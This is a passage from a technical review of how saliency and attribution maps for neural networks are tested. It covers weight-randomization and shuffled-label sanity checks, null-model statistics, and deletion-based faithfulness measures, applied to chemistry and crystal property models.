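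Plain gradients and GradCAM both changed as they should. GradCAM uses the gradient of a label's score to weight the features in the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation hardly changed on any of the networks, although it differs from the plain gradient only in setting negative gradients to zero at every ReLU. Guided GradCAM, the product of GradCAM and guided backpropagation, did not change either. For example, when a network was trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map produced with completely random weights.

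For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, if the maps kept their signs. The correlation stayed high when absolute values were used, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several more blocks were randomized. Randomizing single layers had much the same effect. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports this for another network, VGG-19, where gradient times input showed the bird whichever layer was randomized.

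### Training on shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels destroys the relationship between image and label but leaves the images and the architecture unchanged. A large network can still memorize the shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images of digits and clothing until their predictions matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training examples. The weights came from real training but encoded no rule connecting a digit's shape to its name, so the networks did no better than guessing on new images.

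The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM again changed substantially, as did those from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label. In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, many values changed sign, but the outline of the digit remained. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an analyst could easily mistake such a map for one from a properly trained network.

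This test is more relevant to scientists who use models of materials. They are unlikely to mistake a random network for a trained one, but a network can fit its training data without having learned any chemistry.

### How a map can look right without depending on the model

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. Edges outline the object in a photograph, and the label usually refers to that object, so a picture of the edges seems to explain the label.

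For methods that multiply by the input, arithmetic alone can produce this effect. Suppose the input is (10, 1, 0) and a trained network's gradient is (0.5, −0.8, 0.3). Gradient times input gives (5, −0.8, 0). If randomizing the weights changes the gradient to (−0.4, 0.9, −0.7), reversing every sign, the scores become (−4, 0.9, 0). The ranking by signed score is reversed, but the ranking by absolute value stays the same because the input values determine it. A heat map that shows only the size of each score would look almost the same for both networks.

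Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work which found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input, even though it does not multiply by it. They also show that a convolutional architecture can highlight edges without any training. In a network with one small random filter followed by ReLUs, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge.

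Tokens can stand out in a saliency map for reasons unrelated to the property being predicted. Suppose a pretrained language model had longer embedding vectors for element symbols than for ordinary words. A score that grows with vector length would then tend to highlight the elements in every crystal description, regardless of what the model had learned about band gaps, and a chemist would probably find the map convincing.

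### Disputes about how to measure similarity

Before the full study appeared, the same group published a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which reported rank correlations near 1.0 between integrated-gradients maps from trained and randomized networks on handwritten digits. In a reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) attributed these correlations to two choices in the analysis, a black baseline image and absolute values. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, so with a black baseline they score exactly zero for any network. Taking absolute values makes all the other scores positive, and two sets of scores that share many zeros and are otherwise positive have a high rank correlation even if the positive scores are unrelated.

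The correlation fell to 0 with signed scores and settled at about 0.4 with absolute values and the black pixels excluded. Sundararajan and Taly got almost the same figure, 0.424, by multiplying the images by random vectors, so the remaining similarity came from the input. They say this result does not count against integrated gradients, but that they have not shown the method to be trustworthy. Their point about zeros also applies to text. If the baseline consists of padding tokens, every padding position scores zero for every network, so a comparison of two maps should leave those positions out.

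SSIM has a different weakness. For two patches A and B, it multiplies a factor that compares their means by the factor

$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)},$$

where $c$ is a small constant. If A and B are unrelated noise, their covariance is about zero and this factor is tiny. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, conclude that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score on this test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks often resemble noise, so their good results may partly reflect noisiness.

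Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, estimated the effect of noise by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing. The gradient methods then looked less sensitive to the weights. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, which suggests that noise accounts for only a small part of the difference between methods.

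### The order of the layers

Cascading randomization starts at the output and reaches the lower layers late. Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure while those layers are still trained. If the trained lower layers discard information about the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot use it, whether their weights are trained or random.

Binder and colleagues also prove that strongly active units tend to remain influential after randomization. Suppose two groups of units, equal in size, feed into a randomized layer, and every unit in one group is at least five times as active as any unit in the other. By their formula, the chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 6%. Skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged, preserve even more of the original signal. When they randomized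 one late layer of a network with such connections, its scores for the 1,000 labels remained strongly correlated with the original scores.

Hedström and colleagues compared randomizing the layers in the usual order with starting at the input. In both cases the network's accuracy fell to chance after a single layer was randomized, but the maps, including those from guided backpropagation, changed faster when the lower layers were randomized first. This is a good reason to distrust the intermediate steps of the cascade. However, the order cannot explain the X-ray example, because it makes no difference once every layer is random.

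Researchers still use the cascading test. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which proposes a new attribution method, reports rank correlation and HOG similarity after full randomization and deliberately omits SSIM. In one case, the fully random network's output no longer depended on the image regions that SHAP was scoring, so every region got the same score and the similarity had to be set to zero by convention.

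### Changing the task changes the verdict

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in these tests. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a random network that responds to the image at all may respond to the digit. If the trained network also responds to the digit, similar maps could be correct for both networks.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to use a particular part of the image. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. For intact digits, this network's guided backpropagation map differed clearly from a random network's. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Each reached 99% accuracy, and both guided backpropagation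 and plain gradients highlighted the object that determined the label.

The last task used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and only one photograph in each pair determined the label. Maps from a network with 77% accuracy focused on the espresso, while maps from a random network covered both photographs.

These experiments show that guided backpropagation can depend on the model. They do not show how strongly it does in general, because the evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores over a whole test set. They also do not make the maps that failed to change in the original study more trustworthy, since a map that looks the same for a random network is no evidence of learning, whether the cause is the method or the task. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between the two methods, because both pass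 on suitable tasks.

### What happens with tokens

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran the cascade on BERT, a pretrained language model they had trained further to judge whether film reviews are positive. When they randomized only the top layer, the median cosine similarity between the original and new integrated gradients maps (1 for maps with the same pattern of scores, 0 for unrelated ones) was close to zero, and it stayed there as they randomized more layers. Retraining on shuffled labels also produced visibly different maps.

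Their explanation is that an image map keeps one score per pixel, whereas a text map adds up the scores for all the coordinates of a token's embedding. Positive and negative terms cancel in the sum, so little of the input's own pattern remains. The experiment averaged over only ten examples.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, got a much less reassuring result. They used four pretrained encoders (networks that turn a text into vectors) and four datasets of news headlines, film reviews and biographies. For each text, they listed the 25% of tokens with the highest scores. They then measured the overlap between two networks' lists by dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. Two random lists would overlap by about 14%. The table gives averages over the 16 combinations of encoder and dataset.

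| Method | Two trained networks | A trained network and one with random top layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

The two trained networks differed only in the random starting weights of their top layers and made nearly the same predictions. With plain gradients, a trained network's list matched the list from a network with random top layers as well as it matched the list from the other trained network. Only SHAP showed a clear difference between the two comparisons.

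Part of this agreement may be legitimate, because Zafar and colleagues randomized only the layers above the encoder, and the encoder could still determine which words stood out. But Kokhlikyan and colleagues also left the encoder intact in the first step of their cascade, and their maps changed immediately. The results probably differ because Zafar and colleagues reduced each token's gradient or integrated-gradients vector to its length, which is never negative, while Kokhlikyan and colleagues kept positive and negative scores apart. Random top layers can turn evidence for a label into evidence against it while leaving mostly the same tokens with large gradients.

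If this is right, unsigned heat maps most need a randomization test. These include the band-gap maps of Wang and colleagues, although those come from a graph network, which might behave differently from a text model. Weather maps are more like photographs than sentences, so gradient times input could reproduce a storm's outline simply because the storm is in the input.

### Passing and failing

Failing a randomization test is a reason to reject a saliency map, but passing is only weak evidence that the map explains the model. For example, a method could hash all the network's weights into a single number and use it as the seed for random token scores. Its maps would explain nothing, but it would pass every randomization test because changing any weight would change the map completely.

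Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check for whether the weights have some effect, and not to rank the methods that pass. Rankings depend on the details of the test. Hedström and colleagues devised a version that measures how much more disordered a map becomes after full randomization, and it ranks guided backpropagation above plain gradients, reversing the original result. The maps from all the methods they tested changed to some extent, so all the methods pass the yes-or-no check.

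A map that fails these tests can still be useful for some purposes. Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation, despite failing the tests, found the influential regions better than plain gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients did. This may be because any good classifier of these photographs relies on the main object, so a method that traces objects will do well even if its maps depend little on the particular classifier. Such a map might correctly locate the regions that matter to the network without being evidence that training made them matter.

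### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that an explanation of a network is a statistical estimate, and that researchers should compare it with what the same analysis finds in a null model, a network known to lack the mechanism in question. The paper uses the example of a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

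A null model can have entirely random weights, random weights in one block, or weights learned from shuffled labels. Each answers a different question. For an estimate $T$, such as the correlation between token scores and the measured effects of changing those tokens, one computes $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the real network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ on $B$ null models. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1},$$

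where the numerator counts the null models that do at least as well as the real network. With 20 null models the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099.

The paper's experiments concern probes rather than attributions. Probes are simple classifiers trained to read information out of a network's internal vectors. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing. But when the researchers trained the same probes on 100 randomly reinitialized copies of BERT, no layer of the real model was statistically distinguishable from the copies. Guessing was too weak a baseline, probably because the words themselves carry much of the sentiment and enough information about them survives a pass through random layers.

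Zafar and colleagues found the same problem in a common test of attributions, which deletes tokens in order of their scores and counts how many deletions it takes to change the prediction. On networks with random top layers, every attribution method needed fewer deletions than a random order did, and in one case SHAP needed only about half as many. A network with random layers is still more sensitive to some tokens than to others, so this result does not show a flaw in SHAP. But beating a random order is not evidence that the network has learned anything from its labels.

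*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls comparison with a null model a low bar. Several incompatible explanations can pass this test, and comparing them against more null models will not show which is right.

### A null-model test for a property predictor

Suppose a network predicts band gaps from text descriptions of crystals, and its saliency maps often highlight coordination words such as "tetrahedral". The following test could show whether the highlighting reflects the band gaps.

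1. Set aside some crystals for testing. Train five networks on the rest with the real band gaps, changing only the random seed.
2. Shuffle the band gaps among the training crystals, so that every description keeps its wording but gets another crystal's value, and train a network on the result. Do this for 20 different shuffles, with the same tokenizer, pretrained weights and architecture as before.
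3. Score the tokens of the test crystals with all 25 networks. Keep the signs and leave out the padding.
4. For each test crystal, compute the rank correlation between the scores of every two real networks, and between those of every real and every shuffled network. Average each group over the crystals.

The networks in step 2 should reach about the same training error as the networks trained on the real values. If training stops early, a network with shuffled values may predict the average band gap for every input. Its gradients will then be close to zero, and the real maps will look distinctive for that reason alone.

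If token rankings from real networks agree with each other at 0.7 and with those from shuffled-label networks at 0.65, most of the ranking comes from the wording, the tokenizer or the pretraining. If the figures are 0.7 and 0.1, most of it comes from the band gaps. If both are low, the real networks have no common ranking to interpret. Comparing seeds also detects the scrambling method described above, which would pass an ordinary randomization test but give a different map for every seed.

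A p-value requires one number per network, preferably one that matches the physical claim. Here it could be the share of test crystals in which a coordination word ranks in the top quarter of tokens. Suppose the share is 60% for a real network chosen in advance. If three of the 20 shuffled networks reach 60%, the p-value is 4/21, or about 0.19, and the highlighting of these words is not good evidence that the network learned anything from band gaps. If none do, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The researcher has to choose the words before looking at the maps or correct for the number of words tried. Testing ten words with the usual correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, and a p-value that low requires at least 199 shuffled networks.

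A full shuffle is still a weak test, because it also destroys the relationship between band gap and composition. A network that used "tetrahedral" only as a sign of certain elements could pass it. A stricter test would use compounds that occur in several crystal structures and swap band gaps only among structures of the same compound. A network trained on the swapped values can still learn which compounds have wide gaps, but not how the gap depends on structure within a compound. If coordination words rank as high in this network as in the one trained on the real band gaps, their ranking is no evidence that the latter has learned about structure.

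Shuffling cannot reveal systematic errors in the band gaps, such as those introduced by density functional theory. Networks trained on the same errors may produce maps that agree perfectly.

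## Tests that delete, replace or rewrite the input tokens

A saliency map can highlight the wrong tokens even if it depends on everything the network has learned. An obvious way to check is to change those tokens and run the network again, but with molecules and crystals it is hard to isolate the effect of the change.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let $x$ be the full text, $r$ the highlighted tokens, and $p$ the probability of the label that the model predicts for the full text. As formulas, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are

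$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r).$$

Here $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted tokens. A good map has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Suppose a model gives zinc oxide a 0.95 probability of being a nonmetal, and a saliency map of its description highlights "O" and "tetrahedral". Removing those two tokens lowers the probability to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.65. Keeping only those two tokens gives a probability of 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.05. The map scores well on both measures, since higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

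The result depends on how many tokens count as highlighted, so researchers usually try several numbers and average the results. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) deletes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens in turn. If these deletions lower the probability by 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the average comprehensiveness is 0.38.

That figure means little without a comparison to deleting random tokens from the same text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) deletes the same number of tokens for every explanation method and includes a random choice of tokens for comparison. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each score by the score of a random baseline, so a result above 1 is better than random. Beating a random baseline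 is still a weak test, since Zafar and colleagues found that attributions beat a random order even on networks with random top layers.

### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

The main objection to deletion is that it gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Learning by Self-Explaining* (2023) describes the problem for images, where the output may change because a picture with missing pixels is unusual. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) raises the same objection for text. In the zinc oxide example, the probability may have fallen to 0.30 because the deleted words were evidence for the prediction, or because the model handles sentences with missing words poorly.

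Deletion works even less well on SMILES strings, because removing a token often changes the molecule or makes the string invalid. In acetic acid, `CC(=O)O`, deleting either parenthesis or the oxygen between them gives an invalid string. Deleting the equals sign gives `CC(O)O`, a different compound with two hydroxyl groups, and deleting the last oxygen gives acetaldehyde. Deleting either carbon gives `C(=O)O`, which is formic acid, so both carbons must get the same score even though only one belongs to the acid group.

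Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, propose zeroing part of a token's embedding instead of deleting the token. If a token has an importance of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, their sufficiency test keeps each coordinate of its embedding with probability 0.8 and sets the rest to zero. Their comprehensiveness test keeps each coordinate with probability 0.2. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* describes these soft versions as more robust than deletion. For a molecule, though, zeroing a fifth of a carbon's embedding still produces an input that isn't real, as deleting a bracket from the string does.

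Another remedy is to train models on shortened texts, so that the shortened test inputs resemble the training data. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) did this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, using texts that contained only the passages people had marked as evidence. Training this way produces a different model, so the test can show that the marked passages contain enough information to predict the label, but not that the original model used them.

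### When the model has a default label

A classifier has to predict something even for an empty text. Carton and colleagues describe one that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and labels an empty text "no attack". An explanation that highlights nothing is therefore perfectly sufficient for a harmless comment.

They correct for this with what they call the null difference, the drop in probability when the whole text disappears:

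$$N = p(x) - p(\text{empty text}).$$

With the definitions above, their normalized comprehensiveness is $\text{comprehensiveness}/N$, and normalized sufficiency is $1 - \text{sufficiency}/N$. The best value of each is 1.

If the zinc oxide model gives an empty description a 0.20 probability of being a nonmetal, $N$ is 0.75 and the map's normalized scores are 0.87 and 0.93. If the model instead gives the empty description a probability of 0.93, a map that highlights only "the" and "in" might leave the probability at 0.93. Its sufficiency would be 0.02, which is better than the sensible map's 0.05, but its normalized sufficiency would be zero.

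A measure in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) has the opposite flaw. It is based on the smallest fraction of tokens whose deletion changes the predicted label. If deleting every token leaves the label unchanged, the explanation gets the worst possible score, so no explanation can score well when the model predicts the same label it gives to an empty input.

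### Crystal descriptions and MatBERT

Korolev and Protsenko applied both measures to MatBERT, which they had trained to tell metals from nonmetals. They used 18,167 crystals with calculated band gaps and counted any crystal with a gap above 0.01 electronvolts as a nonmetal. The model slightly outperformed a leading graph network, with a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.845 against 0.827 (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing).

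They compared plain saliency, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME. LIME removes random words from a text many times, fits a linear model to the resulting predictions, and uses the coefficients as scores. For each method, they deleted the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens and averaged the drops in probability. They calculated sufficiency in a similar way.

| Method | Crystals with comprehensiveness above 0.9 | Crystals with sufficiency below 0.1 |
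|---|---|---|
| LIME | 49% | 97% |
| SHAP | 25% | 95% |
| Integrated gradients | 8% | 69% |
| Plain saliency | 2% | 86% |

Comprehensiveness above 0.9 is hard to reach. No single drop in probability can exceed 1, so the probability has to fall close to zero almost as soon as the first tenth of the tokens is deleted. LIME often reached this level, and the gradient methods seldom did.

The comparison favours LIME and SHAP because they work by removing or masking tokens, and the test also removes tokens. Gradients are not designed to predict the effect of deletion. But people who read a saliency map as a list of the words that produced a prediction are assuming that deleting those words would change it, and for this model the map was a poor guide to what deletion would do.

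The sufficiency figures look much better, and a default label may explain part of that. The last of the ten deletions in the comprehensiveness test removes every token, so it measures the null difference regardless of the explanation. A comprehensiveness score very close to zero therefore usually means that the model gave a blank description the same label as the full one, with about the same confidence. For most of the methods, the comprehensiveness scores peaked at both zero and one. Korolev and Protsenko conclude that the methods can extract meaningful explanations for some crystals but not for others. A default label would produce the same two peaks, because crystals with that label would score near zero under any explanation.

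However, it cannot explain all the results. LIME had high comprehensiveness for 49% of the crystals and low sufficiency for 97%, so at least 46% had both. For those crystals, keeping only a small set of tokens preserved the prediction and removing that set changed it, which is good evidence that the model relied on those tokens. For the remaining crystals, sufficiency might have been low whichever tokens were kept. Splitting the scores by predicted label and comparing them with scores for a random order of tokens would show how often this happened.

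### What the highlighted words stand for

To see what MatBERT relied on, Korolev and Protsenko took the top 5% of tokens by LIME score and listed the fifty that occurred most often for metals and for nonmetals. The lists contain element symbols, numbers of neighbours such as "four" and "twelve", shapes such as "tetrahedral", and names of structure types such as fluorite and Heusler. They recognize familiar chemistry in these lists, including the many semiconductors with tetrahedral structures. Counting occurrences also favours words that Robocrystallographer uses in most of its descriptions, so whether a token makes the list depends on how common it is as well as on its influence.

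Many of the tokens are ambiguous. "Cubic" can describe the symmetry of the whole crystal or the local arrangement of neighbours around one atom. The tokenizer cuts the space group P4/mmm into P4, a slash, mm and m, and produces the fragment 3m from several space groups. A high score on such a fragment could reflect one space group or a symmetry element that many groups share. Fragments such as O3 and Te2 are ambiguous in the same way as F6.

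Deletion can make this worse by turning the input into the formula of a different compound. For example, removing F₆ from Rb₂IrF₆Hg leaves Rb₂IrHg, which looks like an alloy, so a model might switch its prediction from "nonmetal" to "metal".

Korolev and Protsenko also compared LIME's token choices with those of an expert, a co-author who had taken no part in analysing the model's reasoning. The expert marked about ten important tokens in each of 287 descriptions. The F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) between these and LIME's top ten was 0.33, which means that two lists of ten tokens share about three. Two random lists of ten from an 80-token description would share 1.25 on average, so the agreement is modest but better than chance.

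The study calls its explanations "faithful and consistent with domain expert rationales", but an overlap of a third is weak evidence of consistency, and a higher overlap would not have made the explanations more faithful. Carton and colleagues tested passages that people had marked as evidence in six text datasets. In five of them, the marked passages were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model overall, than for logistic regression or a random forest. Good models evidently use more of a text, or different parts of it, than people think is necessary.

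### One molecule written in several ways

Rewriting a molecule's SMILES string in another valid form avoids broken inputs. `CCO`, `OCC` and `C(O)C` all represent ethanol, so an explanation about the molecule should give each atom the same score in all three.

Hartog, Krüger and colleagues (2024), in *Using test-time augmentation to investigate explainable AI*, tested this on models that predict the result of the Ames test, a laboratory screen for chemicals that cause mutations. They pretrained transformers on about 1.3 million molecules to translate SMILES strings into a standard form. Then they froze those layers and trained a small classifier on top, using a dataset of 6,717 molecules split into training, validation and test sets. They scored the tokens with integrated gradients, SHAP and six attention-based methods.

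For each molecule, they put the atom scores from different strings into the same order and calculated the cosine distance between them, which is 0 if the two patterns are the same. If `CCO` gives ethanol's three atoms scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and `OCC` gives the same atoms 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the distance is about 0.51. They also calculated the entropy of the scores, which measures how evenly the scores are spread.

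Results differed substantially between the strings. The distances were largest for integrated gradients, SHAP and two methods that combine attention with gradients, and smallest for plain attention maps and for attention multiplied through all the layers. That ranking is partly an artefact of sign, because attention weights are never negative. Two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine distance of only about 0.25, which rises to about 1 if the numbers are given random signs.

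Training made almost no difference to the distances or the entropy. Hartog and colleagues compared the pretrained model with one whose encoder had random weights and one whose weights were all random. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a mutagenic molecule above a non-mutagenic one, where 0.5 is guessing. They report 0.798, 0.763 and 0.474 for the three models in their text, but 0.772, 0.676 and 0.652 in their table. Whichever figures are right, the models differed much more clearly in accuracy than in the consistency of their explanations.

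Hartog and colleagues suggest that the scores reflect the tokenization more than anything the model learned, and they note that consistency varied with the number of carbon atoms. Their suggestion is plausible but does not quite follow from their distances, which compare strings within one model. The scores from a trained model and a random one could vary equally from string to string and still highlight different atoms. The experiment does establish that a molecule's scores change with the string used to represent it, even in a model trained to recognise different strings as the same molecule. Some researchers would attribute this dependence to the models' limited accuracy.

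Consistency was also a poor sign of quality. The distances were larger for molecules from the training set than for test molecules with unfamiliar skeletons, although a model should fit its training molecules best. Averaging the scores over several strings brought different methods and models closer together. But it did not change the entropy or place more weight on the fragments chemists consider dangerous.

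With integrated gradients and SHAP, the atoms in those fragments, called structural alerts, received about 20% of the total attribution, and about the same share in the completely random model. Scores spread evenly over a string would also give the alerts 20% if their atoms made up a fifth of the tokens. So a map that highlights a known toxic group may seem to match chemical knowledge but reflect only the group's size.

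### What a solubility model highlights

Hödl, Kachman and colleagues (2024), in *What can attribution methods show us about chemical language models?*, studied a more accurate model. They fine-tuned MegaMolBART, which Nvidia had pretrained on about 1.45 billion SMILES strings, on measurements of water solubility drawn from a collection of 11,804. On molecules with reliable measurements, the model's typical error was 0.4 to 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly a factor of three in solubility.

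SHAP gave results that a chemist would expect. Single oxygen and nitrogen atoms raised the predicted solubility, and the carbon skeleton lowered it. But SHAP scored atoms one by one and did not pick out whole functional groups, such as carboxylic acids. Hödl and colleagues also doubt SHAP's assumptions, because masking tokens in a SMILES string often leaves an invalid molecule. They compare the procedure to hiding random letters of a word to find out how much each letter matters.

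The second method, which is specific to transformers, multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, keeps the positive results, and carries them back through the layers to the input. In its maps, most of the score fell on a few tokens. These included oxygen and nitrogen atoms, which affect solubility, but also chlorine atoms attached to aromatic rings, which Hödl and colleagues consider not directly related to solubility.

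This method also frequently gave very different scores to groups that are equivalent by symmetry. In ethylene glycol, `OCCO`, the two hydroxyl groups are interchangeable, so the real solubility cannot depend on one more than on the other. A map that favours the first oxygen is therefore wrong about the molecule, but it might still accurately describe the model, which processes the string from one end to the other. Deleting each oxygen in turn could help test this. Deleting the first leaves `CCO` and deleting the last leaves `OCC`, both of which are ethanol. If the model predicts different solubilities for the two strings, it treats the ends differently.

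Hödl and colleagues looked in the model's internal vectors for another explanation of how it works. Before the extra training, a two-dimensional plot of these vectors showed no pattern in solubility. Afterwards, solubility fell steadily along the plot's main axis. They conclude that the model arranges molecules by structural similarity and predicts solubility from their position, without learning which functional groups matter. On this view, the highlighted tokens are those that help distinguish molecules from each other.

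The plot only weakly supports that conclusion. The model's last step was a linear function of the internal vector, so training had to order the molecules by solubility along some direction. A model that recognized every functional group would have produced the same plot. Hödl and colleagues also found that the transformer-specific method gave no score to internal features that lowered the predicted solubility, because those features had zero gradients in the attention layers. The method's failure to separate water-loving from water-repelling groups may therefore be weak evidence about what the model has learned.

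### Masking and swapping words in a newer crystal model

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE-Net*, tested groups of words directly. Their network combines a graph of the crystal's atoms with a Robocrystallographer description, which it uses to adjust how the graph network updates each atom. They first gave each test crystal another crystal's description to check whether the content mattered. The average error in the predicted band gap rose from 0.246 to 0.311 electronvolts, almost the same as the 0.310 of the graph network without text.

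In another version, they replaced the text with a short list of numbers for the crystal's symmetry, dimensionality and coordination. The error was 0.279, so these numbers recovered about half of the benefit. This is better evidence of reliance than a heat map, because it identifies information that improves predictions only when it matches the crystal.

Zhang and colleagues then masked one category of words at a time. Masking composition and the identity of atomic sites raised the error by 28.1%. Masking coordination had the next largest effect, followed by global terms such as the space group, at 15.6%. Masking words about geometric appearance had a negligible effect, so the act of masking does not by itself explain the larger errors.

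The large effect of composition is hard to interpret because the graph already specifies which element sits at each site, so masking the element names removes no information from the input as a whole. The network had been trained with these facts in both sources and did badly when they were missing from one. The 28.1% measures the network's dependence on the text, which could be much greater or smaller than its dependence on composition.

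Masking the categories of words that received more attention than their frequency would predict did not clearly do the most harm. Across seven categories, the rank correlation between this excess attention and the harm from masking was 0.357 (p = 0.432). With so few categories, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so this result neither confirms nor rules out a relationship. Zhang and colleagues accept that attention and sensitivity are not interchangeable, but they still use attention heat maps to argue that the network connects words such as "octahedra" with the right atoms.

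Finally, Zhang and colleagues swapped the names of structure types in the descriptions but left the crystal graphs unchanged. The predictions shifted, and the shifts were reversible across several pairs of structures. The researchers call this a probe of sensitivity and do not present it as a transformation that a real material could undergo. No crystal can match both a description of one structure and the graph of another, so the size of the shift does not estimate how the band gap depends on structure.

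### Saliency against random deletion on graphs

*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the quality of a saliency map depends on the network behind it, which none of the studies above shows. It covers eight kinds of graph network on eight datasets. The networks classify items such as scientific papers, products and web pages from their text and their links to other items.

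For each item, they scored every link within two steps by adding the lengths of the gradients at its two ends. They deleted the top 10% of links and recorded the drop in probability, $F^+$, and then deleted all the others and recorded that drop, $F^-$. These are comprehensiveness and sufficiency for links. They combined them in a harmonic mean,

$$\text{score} = \frac{2F^+(1 - F^-)}{F^+ + (1 - F^-)},$$

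and subtracted the score of randomly chosen links. After multiplying by 100, zero means no better than random.

The average result was 31.3 for a pretrained network called GFT, 27.2 for GraphSAGE and 24.3 for another pretrained network, GIT. The other five networks averaged 14 or less. Results also varied between datasets. GraphSAGE reached 51.8 on a graph of Wikipedia articles and 12.0 on a citation graph. Saliency beat random deletion on average for every network, but it was several times as useful for some as for others.

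If a network classifies papers almost entirely from their own text, deleting links barely changes its predictions, so $F^+$ can be close to zero for the best possible ranking as well as for a random one. The scoring of links is also crude, because one influential paper raises the score of every link attached to it. Guo and colleagues conclude that a saliency map is not necessarily faithful, and they recommend testing whether the highlighted parts are predictive before using them as scientific or molecular evidence. Their averages cannot replace that test on a molecule, where deleting a link means breaking a chemical bond.

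## Tests on models whose correct explanation is known

For a real property, nobody knows in advance which atoms a saliency map should highlight. Researchers can get around this by inventing a property. If they define a molecule as active whenever it contains a benzene ring, the six ring atoms are the correct explanation for every active molecule.

Researchers can turn such a rule into a test in two ways. They can label real molecules with the rule and train a network on the labels, or they can set the network's weights by hand so that it is certain to compute the rule.

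### Training on invented labels

McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, labelled molecules from a large public database with 16 rules, such as "fluoride and carbonyl" (a carbonyl is a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen). They balanced the data for each rule. For a rule about two fragments, a quarter of the molecules had both, a quarter had neither, a quarter had only the first, and a quarter had only the second. They trained two kinds of graph network on each rule and scored the atoms with integrated gradients.

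They graded the maps with what they call the attribution AUC, the chance that an atom in a fragment the rule requires scores higher than an atom outside it. A perfect map gets 1 and random scores get 0.5. The model AUC is the chance that the network ranks an active molecule above an inactive one. The table shows four of the rules.

| Rule | Model AUC: graph convolution | Model AUC: message passing | Attribution AUC: graph convolution | Attribution AUC: message passing |
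|---|---|---|---|---|
| No primary amine | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The networks were almost perfect on all four rules, but the maps were poor for the two rules that combine fragments. Either integrated gradients had highlighted the wrong atoms, or the networks had learned something other than those rules.

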